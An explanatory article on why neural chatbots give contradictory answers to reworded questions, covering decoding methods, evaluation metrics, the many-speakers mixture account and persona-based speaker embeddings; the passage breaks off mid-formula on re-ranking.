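# Why chatbots contradict themselves when a question is reworded, and persona models as a remedy

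## What goes wrong when a chatbot is asked the same thing in different words?

A dialogue model is a neural network that learns from a large store of recorded conversations to produce the next reply. Several research groups began building chatbots this way around 2015. The replies were often fluent and to the point, but the models lacked consistency, which here means giving answers that could all be true of the same speaker.

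*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) includes a table of such failures from a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When asked "Where do you live now?", the model answered Los Angeles. When asked "In which city do you live now?", it answered Madrid, and when asked about the country, it answered England. It also said that it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas, that it was 16 and 18, and that it had studied psychology and English literature. Some of these answers are compatible, since a person can be born in Canada and grow up in Texas, but the ones about its age and where it lives now contradict each other.

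A year earlier Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, had found the same fault in a model that learned from film subtitles. "What is your job?" drew the answer that it was a lawyer, and "what do you do?" that it was a doctor. Questions like these two, which ask for the same information in different words, are semantically equivalent. The fault did not appear every time: the model chose "leader" over "follower" whichever of the two the question put first. Still, Vinyals and Le thought it serious enough to mention in their closing discussion, where they wrote that the lack of a coherent personality makes it difficult for their system to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. (Li and colleagues cite this remark with "impossible" in place of "difficult", which is stronger than the original.)

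### How the model writes a reply

Both chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, a design that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, developed for translating English into French. It has two halves. One network reads the input a word at a time and condenses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector (8,000 numbers in their case). Another network starts from that vector and writes the output a word at a time, until it produces a special symbol that marks the end. At every step the writing network assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary, taking into account the vector $v$ and the words it has already written. The probability of a whole output $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ is the product of these steps:

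$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

To turn the translator into a chatbot, Vinyals and Le changed little except the data. They replaced pairs of English sentences and French translations with pairs of consecutive lines of dialogue, using 62 million sentences of subtitles. In training, the network receives a message and the true reply up to some point, and it outputs probabilities for the next word. If the next word was "fine" and the network assigned it a probability of only 2%, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to raise that probability. It does this for every word of every reply. Training never checks the reply to one message against the reply to another, and the replies come from many different people.

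Training produces a set of probabilities. The step that turns them into a reply is called decoding, and there are several ways to do it.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step, given the words already chosen. This is simple, but it can miss the most likely complete reply. In an invented example, a model asked "Where are you from?" gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "England" 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "I". But that 0.5 is split among many sentences that begin with "I", and the most likely of them might have a total probability of only 0.1, while the one-word reply "England" might have 0.36.

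Beam search guards against this by keeping several unfinished replies at once. As Sutskever and colleagues describe it, the program tries every word in the vocabulary as the next word of each reply, keeps only the best few results, and repeats. When a reply reaches the end symbol, the program sets it aside as complete. They found that keeping two candidates gave most of the benefit in translation, while Li and colleagues kept 200.

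Sampling brings in chance. The textbook account by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, is to lay all the words along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, then pick a random point and print the word found there. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous this is. The program divides the model's raw score $u_i$ for each word by the temperature $t$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

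$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the words that were already likely, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Developers add randomness on purpose because the most likely text is often bad. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the language model GPT-2 the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most likely text, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Unrestricted sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and other nonsense, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely words add up to a fair chance of picking one. Their compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, which excludes the unlikely words.

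### What perplexity and BLEU measure

Two scores dominated the evaluation of these models, and neither one measures consistency.

Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts real text; lower is better. It is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a test text, adjusted for the number of words $N$:

$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives all three equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it were choosing blindly among three options. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each does better on the text "red red red red blue", which it assigns a probability of $0.8^4 \times 0.1 = 0.04096$, for a perplexity of 1.89. The film-subtitle model of Vinyals and Le reached 17, against 28 for a much simpler model that looked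 only at the last few words, which is a real improvement in predicting what people say next. But a model can have low perplexity and still claim to be a lawyer in one answer and a doctor in another, because perplexity doesn't compare the model's answers with each other.

BLEU is a score from machine translation, and higher is better. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, BLEU takes the share of words in the machine's output that also occur in a human reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and calculates the geometric average of the four shares. A cap stops the machine from scoring by repeating a matching word, and a penalty applies to output that is too short. For translation, BLEU tracked human judgement closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on their Arabic–English test.

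In conversation, a good reply may share no words with the one a human gave. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a suggestion to see a movie, which the human turned down and the model accepted enthusiastically. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of zero. On Twitter conversations, they found a rank correlation of about 0.34 between four-word BLEU and human ratings, compared with about 0.95 between two halves of the panel of human judges. On technical support chats, they found no significant correlation between BLEU and human ratings.

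Li and colleagues nevertheless relied on BLEU, citing a 2015 study by Galley and others as evidence that it correlates well with human judgement of replies. Liu and colleagues cite the same study for nearly the opposite conclusion, that the correlation is not strong even with several human references. Liu and colleagues seem to be right, but BLEU is a poor measure of consistency either way. If a human wrote "I live in Los Angeles" and the model writes "I live in Madrid", three of the model's four words match, but the city, the only part that matters for consistency, is different.

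### Four kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" covers several different failures, and a remedy for one need not help with the others.

A chatbot can give different answers to paraphrases of the same question. The Twitter model answered 16 to "How old are you?" and 18 to "What's your age?" Denny Britz used almost the same pair of questions to explain the problem to programmers in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 1*. This is the easiest failure to test for, because the two answers should be the same.

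A chatbot may also give incompatible answers to related questions, where the answers should differ but still be consistent with each other. Li and colleagues give the example of asking for a country and then a city. Answering England and then London is consistent, but answering the UK and then Chicago is not. Likewise, a chatbot that says it is vegan should not later say it loves beef. Detecting these contradictions takes some knowledge of geography or diet, so comparing the words of the two answers is not enough.

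*Contradiction of an earlier turn.* Vinyals and Le also trained a model on chats from an IT helpdesk. In one session, the user reported running Linux. The model later repeated this, then asked in its next line whether the machine had Windows XP or Windows 7. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) treats detecting this failure as deciding whether the last utterance contradicts anything earlier in the dialogue. Such contradictions may be rarer than the published examples suggest. For *CDConv* (2022), researchers read 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots and found roughly one contradiction per conversation of about 30 turns. Just over half were contradictions of the dialogue history, and some of the others occurred within a single reply. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) gives an example of the latter, in which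 a model claimed to have visited a place in a country it had never been to. A sample of 200 contradictory replies written by humans contained no contradictions within a single reply.

A persona is the character that a dialogue model plays, including its background facts, way of speaking and manner towards others. When developers assign a persona, a reply can contradict it even if the model has said nothing on the subject before. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that looks up stories to flesh out a persona. For a third grader who likes Disney World, it found a story that mentioned Disney often but was about an adult at work. A reply that told this story as the speaker's own would contradict the persona. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) counts replies that the described person would be unlikely to give as contradictions,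 even if they are logically consistent with the persona.

These failures overlap. A model that gives its age as 16 and then as 18 in one conversation has both contradicted an earlier turn and answered a paraphrase differently. If it gives the two ages to two different users, it has only answered a paraphrase differently, and a program that checks each conversation separately will miss it. The Los Angeles model had no assigned persona to contradict. Li and colleagues' remedy was to supply one, as a learned vector for each speaker.

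### Wording or chance?

Two answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the wording. With sampling, the same question can get the answer Los Angeles one time and Madrid the next. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that beam search is deterministic. Greedy decoding is too, so with either method the same model gives the same reply to the same input every time. If a reworded question then gets a new answer, the wording is responsible.

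Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable answer, removes the randomness of sampling but can turn a slight shift in probabilities into a flat contradiction. Suppose a model's probabilities for where it lives are 0.40 for Los Angeles, 0.35 for Madrid and 0.25 for London, and rewording the question does not change them. Two sampled answers will still differ about two times in three, while greedy decoding gives Los Angeles both times. If the rewording instead swaps the top two probabilities, sampled answers differ about as often as before, but greedy decoding always switches from Los Angeles to Madrid.

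Varying one thing at a time separates the effect of wording from sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates sampling noise by asking a model each question ten times in identical words, with different random seeds, and measuring the spread of the answers. It estimates the effect of wording from the spread of answers to 30 different wordings of each question at temperature zero. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing the outputs of language models, offers the same two tests as separate modes.

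Running each prompt only once can mislead badly. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for about 36% of the variation in how original the outputs were, and repeated runs of the same model for about 11%. For fluency, the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated runs for 34%, so anyone comparing single outputs would mostly have seen random variation between runs. These were creative tasks, so the percentages do not carry over to questions about age or address.

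The lawyer and doctor answers probably do differ because of wording, since Vinyals and Le describe greedy decoding as their basic method and beam search as an alternative, and neither samples at random. Li and colleagues don't name the decoder behind the Los Angeles table, but they used beam search in their experiments, so wording probably explains those contradictions too. Both papers present selected examples, which don't show how often rewording a question changed the answer. Stronger models have since become much steadier on at least some questions. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly uniform answers to rephrased yes-or-no questions, while the weaker Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split.

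The fault is also older than neural dialogue models. Vinyals and Le compared theirs with CleverBot, a web chatbot launched in 2008 that searches stored conversations for a human reply to a similar line. Discover's *I Chat Therefore I Am* describes its predecessor, Jabberwacky, as reusing people's statements in much the same way, with no long-term memory and considering only the last sentence typed. Human judges preferred the neural model's answers on 97 of 200 questions and CleverBot's on 60, but they rated answers one at a time, so their ratings could not reveal contradictions between answers. On the job questions, CleverBot did no better than the neural model. It said that it worked in mental health, and then that it had no job. Vinyals and Le note that CleverBot's outputs vary from one trial to the next, so chance may explain this contradiction. But CleverBot also drew its lines from many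 people, and its method did not require any two of them to come from the same person.

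## Why does training on many people's conversations produce contradictory answers?

Unlike CleverBot, a neural model composes its replies word by word, but the usual explanation for its contradictions is much the same. Britz wrote in KDnuggets that these models usually give inconsistent answers because they learn from the data of many different users. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that may answer "how old are you?" with 23, 27 or 40. All three are valid replies that occur in the training data because different people gave them.

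Two people who state their age will usually give different numbers, and both will be right. Translation data rarely have this problem, because two translations of a sentence may be worded differently but will mean roughly the same thing.

### A mixture of speakers

Let $m$ be a message, $r$ a reply, and $s$ one of the people whose conversations make up the training data. The probability that $m$ receives the reply $r$ is

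$$p(r \mid m) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid m)\; p(r \mid m, s)$$

Here $p(s \mid m)$ is the probability that the person answering $m$ is $s$, and $p(r \mid m, s)$ is the probability that $s$ would answer with $r$. Multiplying the two for each speaker and adding up the results gives the overall probability of $r$. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for large language models, with an integral instead of a sum. There, $s$ also includes the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals at the time, since the same person may answer differently on a bad day.

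The formula follows from the rules of probability and would hold for any data with more than one speaker. The claim that a trained model comes close to these probabilities also depends on the fact that training lowers perplexity. Suppose that 23, 27 and 40 occur equally often as answers to the question about age. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on these answers. A model that gives 23 a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has a perplexity of about 22, so training would pull it back towards an even split. Kang and colleagues argue more generally that with representative data and complete training, a model's probabilities would match those of the human authors.

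The model averages over all the speakers separately for each message, and nothing in that sum requires two replies to come from the same speaker. Two replies can therefore both be excellent predictions of what someone would write, even if no single person would write both.

### London, then Madrid

An invented example shows how this leads to contradictions, with and without randomness. Suppose the speakers in the training data live in London, Los Angeles or Madrid, they always name their own city, and the question of where they live has two wordings. The table gives the weights $p(s \mid m)$, summed over the speakers in each city.

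| City | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 30% | 25% |
| Madrid | 20% | 45% |

If the model samples its answers and receives the first wording twice, in separate chats, the answers agree with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$, so it contradicts itself 62% of the time even when the wording is the same. If it receives each wording once, the probability of agreement is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.315$. Rewording the question therefore raises the rate of contradiction only from 62% to 68.5%.

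With greedy decoding, the model answers London to the first wording every time and Madrid to the second every time.

Wording can shift the weights because people do not receive messages at random. A question about someone's "flat" is more likely to be addressed to a Londoner than a question about someone's "apartment" is, and students get asked about their major more than pensioners do. A model that has learned such patterns uses a question's wording as a clue to who is answering. In the example, the greedy answer changes only if the ratio of second wordings to first wordings is nearly four times as high among the messages people in Madrid receive as among those people in London receive. A much weaker clue would be enough where the population is closely divided.

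A model can give contradictory answers to related questions even if its weights stay fixed. Suppose 30% of speakers live in Los Angeles, 25% in London, 25% in Madrid and 20% in Manchester. The most common city is Los Angeles, but the most common country is England, with 45%. A model that always gives the most common answer will answer "Los Angeles" when asked for its city and "England" when asked for its country, though no speaker in the data would give both. Li and colleagues' Twitter model gave this pair of answers, and they note an apparent bias towards British users in their data. The pair could have arisen in the same way, though this evidence doesn't prove that it did.

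Earlier answers in the same chat can prevent all this, provided that the model receives them as part of its input. The weights then depend on everything written so far:

$$p(r_2 \mid m_1, r_1, m_2) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid m_1, r_1, m_2)\; p(r_2 \mid m_1, r_1, m_2, s)$$

If only Londoners say they live in London, then once the model has answered London, the Londoners have all the weight. The model therefore answers London to the second wording too. Allowing for jokes and lies changes little. If Londoners name their city 90% of the time and everyone else claims to live there 5% of the time, the earlier answer raises the Londoners' weight under the second wording from 30% to about 89%, so greedy decoding picks London again.

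A new chat starts without the earlier answer, and the weights return to their starting values. Kang and colleagues describe the same effect in models that receive a short description of a person to imitate. If the model invents further traits in two independent runs, the traits will probably conflict, and they write that this "is not a model error". A short description fits many people, and each run picks out a different group of them. Their remedy is to add every new trait to the text that the model receives from then on, because the model has no other record of it.

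### Three causes

Training on many people's conversations produces contradictory answers for two reasons. The model lacks information about who is speaking and what that person has already said, and its training does not directly reward consistency. These problems call for different remedies.

The film subtitles that Li and colleagues used, about 60 to 70 million lines, do not indicate which character speaks each line. Like Vinyals and Le before them, they treated every line as a full turn, although two consecutive lines may belong to the same character or to different scenes. A model trained this way may learn to treat a speaker's next line as a reply to that same speaker. The Twitter data did identify the author of each reply, but an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model does not take that information as input. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) describes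 the result as a model averaged over many speakers. The survey likens a message with many different correct replies to noise for a learning algorithm, and its solution is to give the model a richer input.

*The model receives little history.* Li and colleagues cut their Twitter conversations into windows of three turns: a context, a message and a reply. This left out anything the speaker had revealed earlier. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the Stanford dissertation that incorporates the Twitter work, acknowledges that such systems usually handle one turn, or two at most. A model can then contradict what it wrote a minute earlier because that answer is no longer in its input.

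Training scores each reply separately, so a reply that contradicts an earlier one incurs no extra penalty. The dissertation contrasts this single-turn training with human conversation, which may run to tens or hundreds of turns.

Scoring replies one at a time probably matters least of the three. What someone said earlier helps predict what they will say next, so training should encourage a model to use the conversation history if it receives enough of it, even without an explicit objective for consistency. But people seldom ask the same question twice in one conversation, so the data presumably contain few examples of someone answering a reworded question the same way.

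The causes should also produce different failures. Giving the model more history should reduce contradictions within a chat but not between separate chats. Telling it which speaker to imitate should reduce both, at least on topics where the speaker's own data are informative. If neither worked, the problem would probably be the training objective, or a model too weak to use the information it has.

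### How well does the evidence support this?

In 2016, the idea that chatbots contradict themselves because they learn from many speakers was a plausible inference. The 2018 survey cautiously reports that Li and colleagues "suggested" the training data were "probably" the main cause, while some of the effect may come from the limitations of the learning algorithms.

The most direct test would be to train the same network on the same amount of conversation from a single person and see whether the contradictions disappear. Nobody had enough data to do this. The 74,003 Twitter users whom Li and colleagues selected for being talkative averaged about 92 turns each. The 13 main characters of the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* had 69,565 turns, or more than 5,000 per character, but even the combined total was too small to train a model for open-ended conversation. Li and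 colleagues therefore trained the model on the subtitles first and then adapted it to the television scripts, so it still learned from many anonymous speakers.

A model trained on many people's conversations can still give consistent answers. Li and colleagues describe the most likely reply as "in effect a consensus response", and such a response can be coherent. They give the example of "I'm not pregnant", an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?" because it is true of most people and fits whether the speaker later claims to be a man or a woman. "I'm pregnant" is consistent only if the speaker would also say that she is a girl. A consensus answer may also be too vague to contradict anything. When asked which company it worked for, their model without personas answered, "I work for a company."

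If this account is right, contradictions should appear mainly on questions that people answer differently and that require a specific answer. The published failures fit this prediction, since they concern places, ages and fields of study, but they are weak evidence because they are selected examples.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that consistency depends on more than the number of speakers in the training data. They had crowdworkers chat with several models and rate the consistency of each from 1 to 5. A model trained on Twitter scored 1.95, and three trained on film subtitles scored between 1.96 and 2.15. They also trained models on Persona-Chat, a collection of 10,981 conversations they made by pairing crowdworkers and assigning each a character to play. These conversations also come from many speakers, who played 1,155 different characters. Yet two models that learned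 from Persona-Chat and received no character description scored 2.98 and 3.36, compared with 4.36 for humans.

The number of speakers can't be all that matters, or the Persona-Chat models would have done about as badly as the others. Changing the data raised the score by about a point, whereas giving the Persona-Chat models a character description added only 0.16 in one case and 0.08 in the other. Ratings varied a lot between conversations, so even with 100 conversations per model, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.19. The effect of the data is therefore far too large to be chance, but the description may well have had no effect.

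The better scores probably have several causes. In Persona-Chat, strangers get to know each other, which is a narrower kind of conversation than those on Twitter, and the crowdworkers had a written character to keep to. Better grammar does not seem to explain the scores, at least compared with the Twitter model, whose fluency rating of 3.21 was slightly above the 3.17 of one Persona-Chat model. The networks also differed somewhat in design, which makes the comparison less reliable. The ratings covered one conversation at a time, so they missed any contradictions between chats. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a mixture of speakers alone explains how inconsistent the Twitter and subtitle models were.

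A later experiment with artificial data gives the clearest demonstration that the mechanism can work. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, on average a third from each type, and used them to train an LSTM, the same kind of network as in the Twitter chatbot. The articles had no labels showing who wrote them.

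The trained network then generated new articles, of which 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and 36% only with type O. The collection expressed no coherent view, since about a fifth of all pairs of articles would have one from an A and one from a B. Within an article, though, the network mostly wrote as one author. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for type A articles, 89% of the output was type A and the rest type O.

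This is a small example of the mixture. Separate samples disagree because the model imitates different authors, and the text already written narrows the choice of author. The example also shows that ordinary next-word training can produce consistency within a text if the model receives the whole text, so scoring replies one at a time seems the least important of the three causes. But real speakers are much harder to tell apart than the authors in this example, who recite lists of facts and make their type obvious after a few.

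Some evidence from real text supports this. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and others on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Reviewers often disagree with each other, but each review is usually coherent. The researchers trained a network to predict the text without showing it the star ratings. One of its internal units still came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the rating, reduced to positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

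Another experiment that Andreas discusses shows how far context can shift the weights. Lin and others asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. The prompts contained no information about the questions and changed only what sort of person seemed to be answering.

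Language models also produce contradictions that a mixture cannot explain. Andreas describes a GPT-3 story whose narrator says both that they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died and that she always made it for them when they were a child. No plausible author would have written both sentences. Andreas used greedy decoding, so chance played no part, and the first statement was still in the model's input when it generated the second. The model had the information it needed but failed to infer, or to apply, what it implied about the speaker.

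The many-speakers account is a good inference about the chatbots of 2015 and 2016, but it has not been confirmed, because Li and colleagues did not measure whether rewording a question shifted their model from one group of speakers to another. Andreas showed that mixed and unlabelled data can produce this pattern of contradiction, and the experiments with reviews and prompts suggest that something like it happens in real text. The results from Persona-Chat and the grilled cheese story suggest that the kind of data and the quality of the model also explain a good part of the problem.

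### Language models as imitators of many speakers

Andreas argues more broadly that a language model is a model of a population of writers. In his description, each text comes from an author whose beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something. The model is trained only on the texts, so to predict them well it has to infer something about the author. It starts without any particular set of beliefs, and each word it writes narrows down who the author might be. Andreas concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training data, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything about a given proposition. Beliefs belong to the individual writers it imitates, so the question of where the Twitter model "really" lives has no answer.

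Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, similarly compare a chatbot built on a large language model to a performer in improvised theatre. The chatbot has a distribution over many characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on, whereas an actor with a script has studied one character in advance. They also use the game of 20 questions as an example, because the chatbot need not have settled on an object when the game begins. They offer this vocabulary to describe behaviour and take no position on whether the characters exist as separate representations inside the network. They apply it mainly to base models, which have had only their first round of training on large text collections.

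Kang and colleagues offer some statistical support for the claim that base models reproduce the variety of a population. They compared base models with versions of the same models after post-training, the later training that makes a language model behave as an assistant. A model that has learned the distribution of human replies should predict real human replies about as well as its own. This was roughly true of the base models. After post-training, the models had very low perplexity on their own replies, meaning they predicted them very well, and markedly higher perplexity on human ones. These results can't show that base models reproduce the variety of a population by representing individual speakers.

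Post-training aims to produce something close to the stable speaker that the early chatbots lacked. Kang and colleagues say that, in terms of the mixture formula, post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, so the model answers different prompts in the same voice. They regard this as a defect because they want models that can imitate a wide range of people, but it is the goal for someone who wants a chatbot to give the same answer to two wordings of a question.

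It is less clear where this one speaker comes from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the idea to Andreas, Shanahan and others. Part of their evidence is that assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. Marks and colleagues take such remarks as traces of the people in the training data. They admit that it is often hard to judge whether a behaviour supports their account, and they are unsure how complete the account is.

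In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) also treat the idea as a hypothesis, and explain why it is plausible. A speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so working them out makes the speaker's next words easier to predict. On this view, post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, which may not fit together. Minder and colleagues tried to avoid that by inserting first-person comments from one invented persona into about 10% of the documents used in the first round of training. Their models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, followed the persona's written values better than models trained without the comments. The benefit shrank when the post-training data did not match the persona, as one would expect if post-training works partly by selecting a speaker the model has already learned.

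A model can still speak as other characters after post-training has taught it to answer as one. *The Assistant Axis* reports that several models have a direction in their internal activity that tracks how closely they are acting as the usual assistant. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model became more likely to identify itself as something else.

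## How does a speaker embedding give a chatbot an identity?

In 2016, Li and colleagues built two models that use information about who is speaking, which their Twitter chatbot lacked. Both give every person in the training data a speaker embedding, a vector that the network learns during training and receives whenever it replies as that person. In the mixture formula, this replaces the average over everyone who might answer with the probabilities of a single speaker.

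### The Speaker Model

The simpler of the two, the Speaker Model, changes only the half of the network that writes the reply. That half is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries two lists of numbers from one word to the next: a memory $c_t$, and a hidden state $h_t$ from which it predicts the next word. Each list has $K$ numbers, with $K = 1{,}000$ in the Twitter model. The most recently written word enters as another vector of $K$ numbers, $e_t$. Without any speaker information, each step looks like this, where $\circ$ means multiplying two lists number by number:

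$$a_t = W \begin{bmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ e_t \end{bmatrix}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(a_t^{(1)}) \qquad f_t = \sigma(a_t^{(2)}) \qquad o_t = \sigma(a_t^{(3)}) \qquad l_t = \tanh(a_t^{(4)})$$

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ l_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The network stacks $h_{t-1}$ and $e_t$ into one list of $2K$ numbers and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, $W$. This produces $a_t$, a list of $4K$ numbers, which the network divides into four equal parts, $a_t^{(1)}$ to $a_t^{(4)}$. The function $\sigma$ maps the numbers in the first three parts to values between 0 and 1, so they can act as gates, and $\tanh$ maps those in the fourth to values between −1 and 1.

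The fourth result, $l_t$, is new material for the memory, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it goes in. The gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays, from 0, which erases a number, to 1, which keeps it. Li and colleagues call $f_t$ the memory gate, but most textbooks call it the forget gate. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state and so affects the next word.

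The Speaker Model adds the vector $v_i$ of speaker $i$ to the stack:

$$a_t = W \begin{bmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ e_t \\ v_i \end{bmatrix}$$

The other equations stay the same. The matrix $W$ needs a row for each number it produces and a column for each number it receives. It still produces $4K$ numbers but now receives $3K$ instead of $2K$, so it grows from $4K \times 2K$ to $4K \times 3K$, or from 8 million weights to 12 million. (These equations describe one layer. The network had four, and Li and colleagues don't say whether the vector enters all of them.)

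Splitting $W$ into three blocks of columns makes the effect of the vector easier to see:

$$W \begin{bmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ e_t \\ v_i \end{bmatrix} = W_h h_{t-1} + W_e e_t + W_v v_i$$

The first two terms change with every word, but the third depends only on the speaker. It therefore shifts the gates' inputs by the same amount at every word of every reply, however the user phrases the question. It stays the same in a new chat, where the model has no record of its earlier answers.

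Feeding the vector in at every word matters because information supplied only at the start tends to fade. Li, Galley and colleagues observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) that the message influences the later words of a reply less than the earlier ones. In a reply such as "I live in England", the last word is the one that matters for consistency.

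### How training produces the vectors

The Twitter data covered six months of 2012. Li and colleagues kept users who had replied in 60 to 300 three-turn exchanges, which left 74,003 people and 24,725,711 training sequences. That is about 334 sequences per person, which is hard to reconcile with their reported average of 92 turns per person, and they don't explain the difference.

None of these sequences was labeled with the speaker's age or country. In *Neural Dialogue Generation*, the notes to the published code, Li gives "2 45 43 6|1 123 45" as an example of a training line. The first number on each side of the bar identifies a person, here addressee 2 and speaker 1, and the other numbers stand for words. The speaker's number is only an index into a table of vectors.

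These vectors start as random numbers. Training then adjusts them in the same way as the rest of the network, by raising the probability of the words that the person actually wrote. If $\delta_t$ is the direction in which the gate inputs at word $t$ would have to move to increase the error, then the corresponding direction for the speaker's vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t W_v^{\top} \delta_t$$

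where $L$ is the total error and the sum runs over all the words in that person's replies. Training moves $v_i$ a small step the opposite way.

Suppose a British user writes "mum" where the network predicted "mom". Training then slightly adjusts both the shared weights and that user's vector. American users' replies soon push the shared weights back but don't change the British user's vector. Over many replies, the shared weights come to reflect what speakers have in common, and each vector comes to reflect how its speaker differs from the others.

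The same process tends to give similar vectors to people who talk alike. If two users write "mum" and mention the same football clubs, the network makes similar errors on their replies, and the shared matrix $W_v$ turns these into similar corrections to their vectors. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* compares this to word vectors, in which words with related meanings or functions lie close together. Speakers may lie close together because they share a dialect or often discuss the same subject, such as sport.

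The Twitter model stores 1,000 numbers for each speaker, or 74 million in total, compared with 50 million for its vocabulary of 50,000 words. A few hundred short replies provide little evidence for setting one speaker's 1,000 numbers, so the model depends heavily on what it can carry over from other speakers.

### Borrowing an answer from a neighbour

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two speakers, $i$ and $j$, who both sound distinctly British. In the training data, someone asked speaker $i$ "Where do you live?" and got the answer "in the UK", but nobody asked speaker $j$. Because the two have similar vectors, $W_v v_i$ and $W_v v_j$ are also similar, so the network's gates behave in much the same way for both. Training that raised the probability of "UK" for speaker $i$ therefore raised it for speaker $j$ too.

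This makes the model far more useful, since few people on Twitter state their age, country and occupation within a few hundred replies. It also means the model guesses these details from how a person talks, and the guess may be wrong. For example, it might place a Canadian who picked up British slang from television in London. This doesn't harm consistency as long as the model makes the same guess every time.

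The guess should work better for some facts than for others. Dialect is a good clue to someone's country, and slang is some clue to their age, but neither reveals the name of their employer or what they had for dinner. There is good evidence that online behaviour reveals some traits. *Social Media-based User Embedding (2019)*, a literature review, lists studies that predicted age, gender, personality, occupation and location from vectors built from people's posts, likes or contacts. When people who talk alike don't tend to share an answer, a speaker's neighbours will give different answers, and the model will again average over many people.

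*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) applies the same principle to large language models, placing users with similar preferences near each other in a vector space.

### From probabilities to a reply

Li and colleagues chose each reply in two stages. They first used a beam search to produce a list of finished candidates, each up to 20 words long. At every word, the search considered 200 continuations of each of its 200 unfinished replies, or 40,000 in all.

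The most probable candidate on that list is often bland. In 2015, Li and colleagues asked a model trained on film subtitles "How old are you?" and listed its candidate replies by average log probability per word, where a number closer to zero means more probable. "I don't know" came first at −0.79, while "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. "I don't know" makes up 0.45% of the subtitle sentences and fits almost any question, while the probability of a real answer is divided among many ages.

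The second stage is therefore re-ranking, which reorders the candidates by a different score. For a message $M$, a reply $R$ and a speaker vector $v$, the score is

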